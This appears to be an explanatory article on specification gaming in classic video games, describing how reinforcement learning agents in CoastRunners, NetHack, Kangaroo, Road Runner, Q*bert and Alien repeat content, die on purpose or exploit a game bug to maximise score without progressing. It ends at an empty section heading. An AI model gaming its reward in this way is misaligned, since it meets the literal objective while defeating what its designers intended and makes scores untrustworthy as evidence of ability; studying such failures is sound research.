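# Specification gaming in classic video games: agents that repeat content instead of progressing

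## Game scores as training signals, and what counts as repetition

Specification gaming is behaviour that meets the literal terms of an objective without producing the result its designers wanted. Many of the best-known examples come from video games. Researchers often test learning programs on old arcade and console games, usually with the objective of earning as many points as possible. This mostly works, because in most games playing well earns points. In some games, however, the program finds a place where it can keep earning points, such as a cluster of targets that reappears after every hit, and stays there until time runs out. It may end with more points than a skilled human without having finished the race or cleared the level, and nobody could tell this from the score alone.

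### How an agent learns from points

These programs learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. An agent is a program that observes a game, chooses actions, and changes in training so as to earn more reward. The reward arrives after each action and may be positive, negative or zero. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it sees into an action. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of AI systems that surprised their makers, gives the example of a cleaning robot learning to put away a mug. The robot receives positive reward for bringing the mug nearer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. It tries different arm movements, none of them written by hand, and training makes those that earn more reward more likely.

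A sensible agent has to look further ahead than the next reward, so what training maximises is the return, the total reward from now until play ends:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. Each reward is multiplied by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step it lies in the future. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length survey of the field, gives two reasons for discounting. With γ below 1, the sum stays finite even if play never ends, and the agent has a reason to collect rewards sooner (at γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is fifteen steps away counts for 0.86). The sum does not track where in the game points came from, so it treats ten points for reaching a new level the same way as ten points for shooting an enemy that the agent has already shot five times.

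Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) made this approach famous with *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a separate neural network, with the same design and settings, on each of seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The network took in the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and estimated, for each available joystick action, the return that would follow if the agent took that action and played as well as possible afterwards. The reward was the change in the game's score. Training improved the estimates through a recursion in which the value of an action is the reward it brings plus γ times the value of the best action at the next step. The method beat all earlier ones on six of the seven games and a human expert on three.

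If an action leads back to a place where points are available again, this recursion adds the next round of points to the action's value, along with those from every later round, each discounted more than the last. Every action in the loop gains value from future rounds in this way. These estimates are correct, so the loop is not a sign that learning has failed.

An untrained network's estimates are useless, so Mnih and colleagues had the agent act at random with a probability that started at 1 and fell to 0.1 over the first million frames of a ten-million-frame run. Early on, the agent therefore learns about whatever rewards it happens to reach by pressing buttons at random. It constantly finds points near the starting position but may never find those that require a long, exact sequence of moves, and it can't learn to prefer a reward it has never received.

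### Why researchers used the score

Classic video games already keep score. A program can read the score at every frame without a human watching, and researchers don't have to define good play for dozens of different games. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) had a further reason for using commercial games in *The Arcade Learning Environment*. They wanted to test general competence on tasks that were varied, interesting, and made by an independent party, so that no experimenter could bias the test towards a favourite method. Writing a new reward for each game would have reintroduced some of that bias.

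A score also makes it easy to compare two methods, or a method and a person, at least within one game. Comparing across games is harder because some award single points and others award thousands. Mnih and colleagues counted every gain during training as +1 and every loss as −1, which let them use the same settings for every game. They acknowledged that the agent can then no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones. This could matter a lot for repetition. If a game awards a large bonus for finishing a level all at once, that bonus counts no more than a single small item collected along the way, and the item may reappear.

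Most of this research uses the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues introduced. It wraps an Atari emulator and turns each game into a standard learning problem. The agent receives the screen, 160 by 210 pixels at 60 frames per second of play, and picks one of 18 joystick actions. ALE works out the score and whether the game is over, and the reward is typically the change in score between frames. An episode is one play of the game, from reset to game over.

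Some games, however, can go on forever. In Tennis, for example, an agent could prevent the game from ending by refusing to serve. The ALE therefore lets the user set an episode cap, which limits how long one play can last. The original experiments used a cap of 18,000 frames, or five minutes. The current default is 108,000 frames, or half an hour, according to the Farama Foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide*. An agent that has found a steady loop will score about six times as much under the longer cap, even though it plays the same way.

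The handling of lives also affects training. Most of these games give the player several lives, and the ALE reports how many remain. Some researchers end the training episode whenever the agent loses a life, so that nothing after a death adds to the return. Others let the episode run until the game is over, so points earned after a death also count, even when the agent earns them by replaying a stretch it has just played. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) recommended the second convention, partly because it requires less knowledge of each game. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) reported, as an anecdotal observation, that ending the episode at each death raised scores in some games but was harmful in Montezuma's Revenge.

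The score that papers report usually differs slightly from the quantity that agents are trained to maximise. Machado and colleagues explain that the reported score is the undiscounted sum of rewards over an episode, while most agents train on the discounted sum because this gives better results in practice, even on the undiscounted measure. They also warn that score alone is "not necessarily an indicator of AI progress", since in some games an agent can maximise it by getting stuck in a loop of small rewards and ignoring what a human would consider the point of the game. They still used score because nearly everyone else did.

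### Why old games pay twice for the same thing

The loops come from the games' original design, which made sense for human players. Many arcade games had no ending. They ran in cycles that grew harder until the player lost, and the score recorded how well the player had done. Atari 2600 games, many of them converted from arcade games, inherited this pattern. Hardware limits probably encouraged repetition too. A cartridge typically held two to four kilobytes, enough for only a few distinct screens, and the console had 128 bytes of working memory, so even tracking which items a player had already taken used a noticeable share of it.

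The simplest case is the respawn, in which an item or enemy reappears after the player has collected or destroyed it, and any points it carries can be earned again. After a death, the game often returns the player to the start of the level, or of some part of it, with the score intact and the items back in place, so the player can collect the same points again. This is normally a poor strategy because lives run out. But many games also award an extra life each time the score passes some threshold, and if one pass through a section earns enough points to replace the lost life, the player can repeat the section indefinitely.

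Human players could also repeat content for points, and some did. Most had reasons to move on, such as boredom or wanting to see the next screen, and later levels often give more points. An agent is trained only to maximize its return. Whether a particular game rewards repetition depends on its scoring rules, which differ so much between games that the Farama Foundation's *Environments* page refers users to the original game manuals for them.

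### Specification gaming, score exploits and repetition

The opening definition of specification gaming follows *Specification gaming* by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), who had collected about 60 examples by then. In one, a robot arm was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the blocks.

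Krakovna and colleagues point out that people can view such behaviour in two ways. To someone testing a learning algorithm, the flipped block is a good sign, because the algorithm found an efficient way to earn the reward. To someone who wants the blocks stacked, it is a failure caused by the reward rather than the algorithm. Atari agents don't fit neatly into either view. The researcher asked for points and got them, so the agent succeeded in the first sense, but this becomes a problem when somebody offers the score as evidence that the agent can play the game.

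Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues use a narrower term for games, *score exploit*, for when an agent maximises the score without achieving the game's stated objective. They list eight Atari games in which simple random exploration is enough to find one, including Road Runner, Kangaroo and Seaquest. They call their classification rough, and it does not describe what the agents did in each game. A score exploit need not involve repetition, since a bug that awards a million points at once would also qualify.

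Repetition, in the sense that matters here, is a score exploit that earns points again and again from the same part of a game. A case counts if it meets three conditions:

1. The agent earns points from content it has already played.
2. A path forward is available, and the agent does not take it.
3. The designers wanted the agent to take that path.

The first condition alone is far too broad. In Freeway, the agent steers a chicken across a busy road, scores when it reaches the far side, and starts again from the bottom of the screen. Every point comes from crossing the same road, but the game consists only of that crossing, so an agent that keeps repeating it is playing well.

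"Available" in the second condition means that the game offers the path, whether or not the agent has discovered it. Two agents might circle the same targets, one because it never learned to steer the rest of the course and the other because circling scores higher than finishing. Both count as repetition. The difference matters for fixing the behaviour, because better exploration could help the first agent but not the second.

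The third condition is the most open to argument because it depends on the intentions of both the people who made the game and the people who trained the agent. These intentions usually agree, since researchers who pick a racing game want the agent to race. If a game has no ending and its manual simply invites the player to score as high as possible, farming a respawning enemy may just be skilled play, and a critic would need other evidence of what the designers intended.

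The boat in the racing game CoastRunners meets all three criteria. It went in circles hitting the same blocks repeatedly, it could have followed the course to the finish, and the intended goal was to complete the race quickly.

A well-known program that paused Tetris to avoid losing is not an example of repetition. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes the program, which played Nintendo Entertainment System games without reinforcement learning. It used a recording of a person playing to find which of the console's 2,048 bytes of memory tended to increase, and treated further increases as winning. It then used an emulator to look ahead for sequences of button presses that raised those bytes. In Tetris, it completed no lines and, in Murphy's judgement, placed pieces worse than at random, perhaps because placing any piece immediately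 earns a few points. Just before a piece would have ended the game, it paused and never unpaused.

The pause collected no points from content already played, and the program could no longer progress because the next piece meant defeat. One can still call it specification gaming. When the same program paused another game, Bubble Bobble, Murphy suspected that it counted the pause as modest progress because some bytes, such as the position in the music, kept rising. But stalling to avoid a loss differs from repeating content to collect points. It is closer to a result that Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues reported for Tennis and two other Atari games, where a policy of doing nothing outscored every learning agent because an agent that doesn't play loses no points.

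Plain bad play also fails the test, though it can look similar because the agent stays in one area and makes no progress. Montezuma's Revenge has levels of 24 rooms full of traps. To leave the first room, the player must climb ladders, dodge a creature, fetch a key and carry it back to a door. In experiments by Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, a standard agent had seen two rooms after 50 million frames, and agents of that type scored close to zero. The game had a path forward that the designers certainly wanted players to take, but the first condition was not met because the agent earned almost no points from old content or new. A second agent, which received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens, got to 15 rooms in the same number of frames, so the first agent had most likely just never found the way forward.

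## Targets and monsters that come back: CoastRunners, NetHack and Kangaroo

### CoastRunners

The boat in CoastRunners is probably the most famous agent to repeat part of a game instead of finishing it. Almost everything known about it comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a short post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI.

CoastRunners is a boat racing game. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly and preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games and assumed that an agent with a high score would have raced well. The score was a proxy, an easily measured quantity used in place of the actual goal.

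The agent found an isolated lagoon with enough room to turn in a large circle. It could knock over three targets there, and each one reappeared a little later. The agent timed its turn so that it always reached the targets just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but it still scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

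Clark and Amodei also make the stronger claim that the loop scored more than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way. If so, even an agent that knew the whole course would have earned more reward by staying in the lagoon, so the problem was not a lack of exploration. They give no figures for this and don't explain how OpenAI worked out the best possible score for a normal race.

Clark and Amodei also don't name the learning algorithm or report the raw scores, how many times they trained the agent, or how many of those runs ended in the lagoon. Nor do they say who the human players were, how many there were, how much practice they had, or whether anyone had asked them to go for points. I would not read much into the 20 percent figure, because people who thought they were in a race had little reason to stay in the lagoon, and someone told to maximise points might have found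 the same trick.

 

Several later accounts mistakenly call CoastRunners an Atari game. OpenAI trained the agent through Universe, software it had released about two weeks before Clark and Amodei's post. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), the launch announcement, lists Atari 2600 games, which came from the ALE, separately from Flash games, which ran in a web browser. It also reports that reinforcement learning had worked on "several racing Flash games". The description attached to the screenshot in Clark and Amodei's post calls CoastRunners a web game. Neither post states outright that it was a Flash game, but together they leave little doubt.

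The error has spread quite widely. In August 2026, Dharna and colleagues described CoastRunners as an Atari game and used it to illustrate an ALE convention. *Case Study*, a teaching text from Broadview Press, mentions Universe and Atari in the same sentence. *Incident 65*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the boats as planes. The confusion with Atari probably arose because Universe also included Atari games.

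In the ALE, software can read the score from the console's memory. Flash games store their scores in too many different ways for that, so Universe used a neural network to read the score off the screen while the game ran in real time. Because the CoastRunners experiment ran in Universe, researchers can't rerun it in the ALE or use the ALE's standard episode cap to infer how long the boat was allowed to circle. OpenAI has since deprecated Universe. Its starter agent used an algorithm called A3C, so A3C is a reasonable guess, but only a guess, for the algorithm that trained the boat.

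### Why the targets stopped marking the route

Giving points for targets along a route is a reasonable way to reward racing. If every target disappeared for good after one hit, a boat that had cleared the targets around it could earn more only by going where others remained, usually further along the course. The score would count the different targets the boat had reached, which would be a fair measure of how far it had got.

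Because the targets respawn, the score depends on the number of hits, regardless of where they happen. If each target is worth 10 points, a boat could score 300 by hitting thirty targets spread around the course or by hitting the same three targets ten times each, and the training algorithm could not distinguish between the two.

For a loop to score well, the targets must respawn and the boat must be able to reach enough of them quickly. Dharna and colleagues argue that the agent would probably not have learned to go in circles if the targets had been in slightly different positions or the lagoon had not been there. They conclude that designers have to examine the whole environment together with the reward function.

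Nobody seems to have tested this on CoastRunners, but the size of the margin makes it plausible. The agent reached about 120 percent of the human score by hitting three targets. If nearly all its points came from the lagoon, removing one target without changing the timing would have cut its score by a third, to about 80 percent of the human score. Racing would then have earned more points, at least for an agent that could race as well as the human players.

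This is not entirely reassuring, because with two targets in the lagoon the reward would have been just as loosely connected to racing, and OpenAI would have had no reason to notice. Rearranging the targets also removes only one loop at a time, since any cluster of respawning targets with room to turn might support another. Clark and Amodei's suggestions, such as learning from human demonstrations or feedback, would instead change what the agent learns from.

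### NetHack

The CoastRunners agent could conceivably be rewarded for crossing the finish line, but rewarding a win hardly works in NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game that displays its world as text. To win, the player has to descend through more than 50 levels, retrieve the Amulet of Yendor and carry it back to the surface, which players call ascending. The program generates new levels for every game, and death is permanent. A winning game lasts hundreds of thousands of steps.

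A program can easily detect a win, but an agent that starts by pressing keys at random will never get one. If only winning earns reward, every game it plays returns zero and it has nothing to learn from. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022), in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, knew of no bot of any kind that had ever ascended (won the game) in NetHack 3.6.6, the version their contest used.

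Researchers therefore usually train on the game's score. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which introduced the standard software for connecting agents to the game, defines a task in which the reward at each step is the increase in score. The full scoring formula is complicated, but early in the game the score comes mostly from killing monsters and descending to new levels.

An agent can earn points for reaching a new level only by going deeper, but NetHack keeps generating monsters on levels the player has already explored. An agent can therefore stay near the entrance, where the monsters are mostly weak, and keep earning points by killing them. The same software offers another task that rewards gold. Its designers expected that task to push agents deeper, because an agent that has picked up the gold on one level has to look for more elsewhere.

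The 2021 NetHack challenge, held with the machine learning conference NeurIPS, offered a prize that depended on the score. Entrants could train an agent or write one by hand, and they made 631 submissions over 144 days. The organisers ranked entries by number of ascensions, then by median score, then by mean score. Nobody ascended, so the median score decided the ranking.

Hambro and colleagues knew that score was an imperfect measure. Human games that end in ascension score 6.98 million points on average, so a high score generally goes with good play. Yet a player can ascend with as few as 12,200 points, and some experts try to win with the lowest score they can. In their conclusion, the organisers write that many teams pursued score at the expense of getting deeper into the dungeon.

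The clearest evidence is in the organisers' record of which levels the agents visited. The neural entries ranked first and third in their category appear to have restricted themselves to the first level, although a character could still reach others by accident, for example by falling through a hole. Staying put hurt even the score, because an agent that does not explore soon runs out of food. Many agents fainted from hunger before they died, and the organisers think that camping probably contributed.

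Using the median score probably made camping more attractive. The contest rotated through NetHack's starting characters, some of whom, such as the Valkyrie and the Samurai, are much stronger than others, such as the Tourist and the Healer. A median doesn't depend on how far the best games exceed it. The winning entry's median was 5,300, so a Valkyrie that scored 30,000 would have helped it no more than one that scored 6,000. Keeping a weak character alive longer could raise the median, and the upper levels are the safest place to do that.

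Some entries quit once they had enough points, apparently to save evaluation time. The top neural entry quit 46 percent of its games, and the second-placed hand-written entry quit 44 percent.

Dharna and colleagues write that many high-scoring agents in the contest "learned" to camp on early levels and kill monsters. The camping is well supported, but there is much less evidence that the agents learned it. People wrote the top three entries overall by hand, and Hambro and colleagues describe the restriction to upper levels as intentional. Even the best neural entry, by team RAPH, used a trained network only for fighting and hand-written rules for exploring, so the decision to stay on the upper levels was most likely a human one.

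This makes NetHack weaker evidence than CoastRunners about what reinforcement learning will discover. It is still good evidence about the score, and perhaps better in one respect, because people who understood the game and knew its real objective also concluded that camping would score well.

The overall winner, AutoAscend, is a less clear case. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024) describes its strategy as staying on the first level until the character reached experience level 8, then descending rapidly. A cautious human might do much the same, because a stronger character is more likely to survive further down. Delaying the descent for this reason is preparation for progress, unlike staying on the first level for the whole game. About one in twenty of AutoAscend's Valkyries reached dungeon level 10, and about as many passed 30,000 points, though usually not in the same game.

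Researchers still train on NetHack's score, but some no longer rely on it to judge the result. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, a September 2026 paper on agents built from language models, uses the increase in score as the reward in its main NetHack training task. It also reports a separate measure of progress from BALROG, a 2025 benchmark, on the grounds that score does not always match progress towards winning. The agent's current depth would not be enough to measure progress, because good players sometimes return to earlier levels or enter side branches such as the Gnomish Mines. An agent trained this way may still learn to camp, but the separate measure gives readers a chance of noticing.

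### Kangaroo

In Kangaroo, an Atari 2600 game, a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to rescue her joey from the top of the level while monkeys throw coconuts at her. She can punch the monkeys for points. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues include the game in their list of score exploits but give no details.

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) report that their Kangaroo agents learned to fight the monkeys instead of climbing to the joey, because punching monkeys earns more reward.

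The researchers mainly wanted to build agents whose decisions a person could inspect. These agents received a list of the objects on the screen, with their positions, sizes and colours, instead of pixels. From this list they calculated relations such as the distance between two objects. The researchers trained a small network to choose actions from these relations, then converted it into a decision tree. They tested these agents on nine Atari games and averaged the results over three runs of each configuration. Every agent was trained for 20 million frames with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

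In Kangaroo, agents trained on the ordinary score scored well but did not complete levels. When the researchers added a reward based on the distance between the mother and the joey, the agents achieved a level completion score of 100 percent.

Three runs is a small number, but the experiment, unlike the CoastRunners post, compares two rewards in the same game and measures the intended goal separately from the score. It shows that these agents were capable of reaching the joey, but not quite that they stayed with the monkeys because the monkeys were worth more points. A reward for getting closer makes the joey more valuable, but it also guides the agent toward it, which would help an agent that had never found the route.

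A companion paper, *HackAtari* (2024), emphasizes difficulty, saying that agents punch monkeys because the joey is harder to reach. It offers modified versions of Atari games, and agents do reach the joey in a version of Kangaroo without monkeys. But removing the monkeys removes both a danger and a source of points, so this result fits either explanation.

Both explanations may well be true, but better exploration would help only with the difficulty of the climb. Counting every gain as +1, as Mnih and colleagues did, could make the monkeys even more rewarding relative to the climb.

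A cleaner test is now fairly easy to run. *JAXtari* (October 2026) presents a faster, more easily modified version of the ALE, with an option for Kangaroo that gives negative reward for punching monkeys. This removes the incentive to punch them but leaves the monkeys and their coconuts in the game. If agents trained this way climbed to the joey, the points for punching were probably what had kept earlier agents from doing so. If they still failed, the difficulty of the climb would be the better explanation.

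## Losing lives to replay a level: Road Runner and Q*bert

The boat in CoastRunners and the agents in NetHack stayed where targets or monsters reappeared on their own. In Road Runner and Q*bert, agents have learned to die on purpose to earn the same points again. In both games, it is surprisingly hard to find out what the agents lose by dying.

### Road Runner

In Road Runner, which Atari published for the 2600 in 1989, the player runs along a desert road, chased by Wile E. Coyote. The game has eight levels, each harder than the last, according to Arcade History's *Road Runner [Model CX2663]*. The player starts with three lives and can lose them to the coyote, trucks, land mines, cliffs and falling rocks.

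The player earns points by eating seeds along the road, eating steel shot and destroying the coyote, according to Farama Foundation's *Road Runner*. The player can do all of this without finishing a level. In other versions of the game the Road Runner grows faint if he doesn't eat, but on the Atari 2600 the seed only gives points, according to MobyGames' *Road Runner*. Trucks and mines can also knock out the coyote, and he comes back after a few seconds, according to TASVideos' *Road Runner*, so the player can score from him repeatedly.

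The game does let players progress. In *Submission #6390*, Lobsterzelda presented a run that beats all eight levels in under seven minutes without a death. The run is tool-assisted, meaning its maker worked out the inputs in an emulator instead of playing live.

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) gives the best description of the exploit. The agent collects points in part of Level 1, then gets itself killed at a precise moment. The game makes it repeat part of the level, where it earns points again. If it survived, it would go on to Level 2, where it earns less because that level takes a long time to master. The paper doesn't specify the moment or how much of the level the agent repeats. Presumably the best time to die is the last moment at which the game will still send it back.

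Losing a life to replay a level can raise an agent's total score. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the repeated stretch of Level 1 is worth 4,000 points, and the agent can collect only 1,000 on Level 2 before it dies there. If it always moves on, it earns 4,000 on Level 1 and 1,000 with each of its three lives on Level 2, for a total of 7,000. If it dies twice near the end of Level 1 and moves on only with its last life, it earns 4,000 three times and 1,000 once, for a total of 13,000. The advantage disappears once the agent can earn 4,000 per life on Level 2.

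The exploit therefore depends on the agent being bad at Level 2. In CoastRunners, by contrast, circling the lagoon scored more than any normal race could, if Clark and Amodei were right. Saunders and colleagues call the Road Runner exploit a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change improves, although a very different policy would score higher. They add that a human gamer would never get stuck there. A person can accept a few low scores while practising Level 2, but an agent that tries it gets less reward and learns to go back to dying.

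Each replay also uses up a life. With three lives and no way to earn more, the agent could replay the stretch only twice, and so at most triple its points there. Saunders and colleagues don't say whether it gains extra lives.

The agent can learn the exploit only if the training episode continues after a death. If the episode ends at that point, the agent has no reason to die on purpose.

Little has been published about this. For the exploit, Saunders and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Bellemare and colleagues, which lists Road Runner as a game with a score exploit but contains nothing about deaths or Level 1. Saunders and colleagues had trained agents on the game, though, and had probably seen the behaviour themselves. Also in 2017, Hester, Vecerik and colleagues wrote in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* that agents typically reach superhuman scores in Road Runner through a score exploit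 that looks very different from human play, but they didn't describe it either. Their paper and the 2016 one both came from Google DeepMind and share an author, Tom Schaul, so they may well rest on the same observations.

### What later Road Runner scores rest on

Hester and colleagues had a person play five games of Road Runner, with scores from 8,400 to 20,200 points. A program that only imitated those games averaged 8,795. Their two reinforcement learning agents averaged 50,200 and 51,688. The agent that averaged 50,200 had started from the recordings of the human games, so seeing ordinary play did not lead it to a different result.

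"Superhuman" means little here because the human games appear to have been very short. The five games total 5,574 recorded steps. If each step covered four frames, as it did for the agents, the person played for about six minutes in total, or roughly 75 seconds per game. Lobsterzelda's optimised run took about 50 seconds per level, so the person is very unlikely to have got past Level 2.

There is some indirect evidence on whether scores of this size require deliberate deaths. Bellemare and colleagues trained agents in two settings, one in which the episode continued after a death and one in which it ended there. Only the first gives an agent a reason to die. Their average Road Runner scores after 200 million frames were:

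| Agent | Episode continues after a death | Episode ends at each death |
|---|---|---|
| A3C | 36,934 | 41,059 |
| A3C with a bonus for unfamiliar screens | 49,030 | 50,646 |
| DQN, the method of Mnih and colleagues | 31,614 | 24,933 |

Only DQN's score is lower in the right-hand column, by about a fifth. If replaying Level 1 had produced most of the points, the scores in that column should be much lower. An agent can apparently reach 50,000 points without any incentive to die, perhaps by repeatedly knocking out the coyote or just by playing well.

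The settings also differed in another way, which confounds the comparison. In the setting where episodes continued, the emulator repeated the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one a quarter of the time. That makes the whole game harder, especially timing a death precisely. The easier controls in the other setting could have made up for the loss of the exploit.

Scores have since risen much higher. Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, reported 168,665 points for Agent57 after 90 billion frames of training. Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of a standard Atari set. Their own agent, MEME, averaged 447,833 after 200 million frames and 399,512 after a billion. They don't discuss how the agents earned these scores.

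Nobody seems to have shown whether the later scores depend on the exploit. Two extra passes over part of Level 1 could hardly produce 400,000 points, so MEME must either have found a source of extra lives or be doing something else, perhaps just playing the later levels after learning them. A log of the level on which each death occurred would largely settle this.

### The Freiburg experiment

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, and landing on a cube changes its colour. Turning every cube to the target colour completes the round. A purple snake called Coily chases the player, who can get rid of it by luring it over the edge of the pyramid.

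Parker Brothers' *Q bert 1988 Atari 2600 instruction manual* (1988) lists 25 points for each cube, 500 for luring Coily off the pyramid and a bonus of 3,100 for each completed round. The Atari 2600 pyramid has six rows, one fewer than in the arcade, according to Arcade History's *Q\*bert [Model PB5360]*. Six rows make 21 cubes, so clearing the first pyramid earns 3,625 points, a little more than luring Coily off seven times.

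In 2016, Bellemare and colleagues listed Q*bert among the games that are hard to explore, not among the score exploits. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter then found two exploits in it in *Back to Basics* (2018).

The three researchers, at the University of Freiburg, were not looking for exploits. OpenAI had recently trained Atari agents with an elaborate kind of evolution strategy, and they wanted to know whether a basic version from the 1970s would do as well. An evolution strategy does not work out which actions led to reward. It varies whole policies and keeps what scores well:

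1. Start with a neural network, here one with about 1.7 million adjustable parameters.
2. Make 798 copies and add different random noise to the parameters of each.
3. Let every copy play one game, and rank the copies by final score.
4. Take a weighted mean of the best 50 as the new network, and repeat.

The copy ranked i has a weight proportional to log(50.5) − log(i), so the best copy counts about 2.4 times as much as the tenth, and the fiftieth hardly counts.

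This procedure is well suited to finding strategies that involve dying. It judges each copy by its total score, with no discount factor, so points earned long after a death count in full. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also let each episode continue after a death so that the agents could learn strategies spanning several lives.

They trained on eight Atari games, with three runs per game for each method. Each run used 400 processors for ten hours, which they treat as equivalent to 800 processors for five hours. Episodes could last up to 25,000 steps, which at four frames per step is 100,000 frames, or just under 28 minutes of play. After training, the final network from each run played 30 test games, each starting after a random wait of up to 30 steps to vary the starting conditions.

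### Luring Coily over the edge

In Q*bert, one agent collected some points at the start of the game and then stopped trying to complete the first pyramid. It waited until the snake Coily was right next to it, then jumped off the edge. Coily followed and died too, which earned the agent points. The agent then came back and did the same thing again.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues explain that the agent loses a life with each jump, but killing Coily earns it enough points to regain that life, so it can repeat the loop.

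Players of the game give a different explanation. In March 2018, one player in the forum thread *qbert infinite points* (mckafka99, 2018) described luring Coily to the top of the pyramid and jumping off just as it arrives. Coily jumps too, and the death doesn't count. The poster said this works every time. Atari Compendium's *Q\*BERT*, a list of the game's tricks and bugs, includes this one and says a person can use it to pass 100,000 points without leaving the first pyramid. It also lists the Freiburg agent's version, a jump to the left from a slightly different cube, and says the player doesn't lose a life that way either.

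The players are probably right. According to Parker Brothers' manual, a player gets an extra life after the first five rounds and another for every four rounds after that. Points don't earn extra lives. An agent that never completes the first pyramid has completed no rounds, so under these rules it could not earn back any lives. The manual might be wrong, and the researchers did watch their agent play. But someone watching would see the agent die and still have lives left whether or not it had earned one, and anyone who knows other arcade games might naturally guess that points earn extra lives.

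Ending the training episode at each lost life would remove the incentive to die in Road Runner. In Q*bert it might do nothing, because software usually detects a death by a drop in the number of lives, and that number would not change. The agent could keep jumping off the pyramid without ending the episode.

It is less clear why the agent preferred luring Coily to clearing pyramids. Clearing a pyramid is worth as many points as seven lures, and the human player in Hester and colleagues' study scored between 80,700 and 99,450 in this game. Most likely the agent was poor at clearing pyramids, while luring Coily was safe. Luring would then be a local optimum like the one in Road Runner.

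The agent may not have scored very highly, either. Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't say which run produced it. Their three main runs averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points, and the first score almost certainly came from the other exploit. Even if all 16,673 points in the second run came from Coily, the agent lured it only 33 times in up to 28 minutes. Either the loop was slow, it broke down early, or the agent came from one of the additional runs in which the researchers varied how many of the best copies to keep.

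### The blinking pyramid

Another agent did complete the first pyramid, then jumped from cube to cube, seemingly at random. The game did not move on to the second round. The cubes began to blink, and the score quickly rose to nearly a million before the episode reached its cap. Chrabaszcz and colleagues call this a bug in the game and say they don't know what causes it.

The agent could not do this reliably. In 22 of the 30 test games, the same network got a low score. This explains the strange entry in their results, a mean of 263,242 with a standard deviation of 433,050. Suppose that each of the 8 successful games scored H and each of the other 22 scored L. Then:

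mean = (8H + 22L) / 30 = 263,242

standard deviation = (H − L) × √(8 × 22) / 30 ≈ 0.44 × (H − L) = 433,050

Solving these gives H ≈ 981,000 and L ≈ 2,100. H fits the researchers' "close to 1 million". L is more surprising because it is less than the bonus for completing one round. In a typical bad game, the agent probably died before clearing the first pyramid, so it never reached the bug.

None of the 30 games therefore had a score close to the mean. The mean makes this agent look far better than the person who scored between 80,700 and 99,450, but its median must be around 2,000, which suggests it can barely play.

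The bug is in the game itself, not just the emulator. In mckafka99's thread, one player reported reproducing it on a console by following the agent's moves, pausing for a split second when the level ended, and then moving again. Atari Compendium also describes the pause as essential, because without it a red Coily appears and the next round starts normally. Another player in the thread remembered running into the bug years earlier by moving the joystick while the game was still adding up the end-of-level bonus, but had always died before gaining anything from it. Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade original but did not know the Atari version's code, said in BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* that it "certainly doesn't look right".

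Although this case involves a bug, it meets all three conditions for repetition. The agent was earning points on a pyramid it had already cleared, it could have left, and the designers obviously meant players to go on to the second round. According to Atari Compendium, jumping onto the remaining disc at the lower left of the pyramid returns the player to the normal game. Unlike with the lure, getting better at the later rounds would not have given the agent much reason to leave. Staying on the blinking pyramid earned it nearly a million points per game, far more than it was likely to earn by moving on.

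Later agents have reached similar scores, but it is not known how. Kapturowski and colleagues list a Q*bert score of 437,607 for Agent57 after 90 billion frames, and 238,454 for MEME after a billion frames, with a deviation of 272,387. The Freiburg agent also produced a deviation larger than the mean when it found the bug only some of the time, but this could equally come from some runs learning to survive much longer than others. According to Arcade History, the game repeats its fifth and last level, so an agent that plays well can also keep scoring for as long as it stays alive.

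### Waiting at the spawn point in Alien

The Freiburg experiment produced another case of repetition, but without deliberate deaths. In Alien, a maze game, one item makes the player temporarily invincible and able to kill the enemies that normally chase it. The agent learned to pick up the item, go to where new enemies appear, and kill them as they arrive. But it couldn't tell when the invincibility ran out, so the enemies eventually killed it.

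Chrabaszcz and colleagues partly attribute this to using the game's real point values instead of following Mnih and colleagues in counting every gain as +1. The Freiburg agents sometimes pursued the most valuable targets at the expense of the game's main objective. Counting every gain as +1 might have made this spawn point less attractive.

Waiting for enemies did not produce a high score. The three main runs on Alien averaged between 4,581 and 5,879 points, while the person who played for Hester and colleagues never scored below 9,690. Agents trained with the same method also got stuck in Seaquest, where they dived to the bottom of the sea, shot left and right, and quickly ran out of oxygen. They averaged below 3,000 points, against at least 56,510 for the person. An evolution strategy keeps whatever beats the other copies at the time, so a low-scoring loop can survive if slightly different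 policies score even less. Checking for repetition only when scores were unusually high would have missed the Alien agent.

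## Staying on one level in Montezuma's Revenge: the treasure room, the middle room and the returning key

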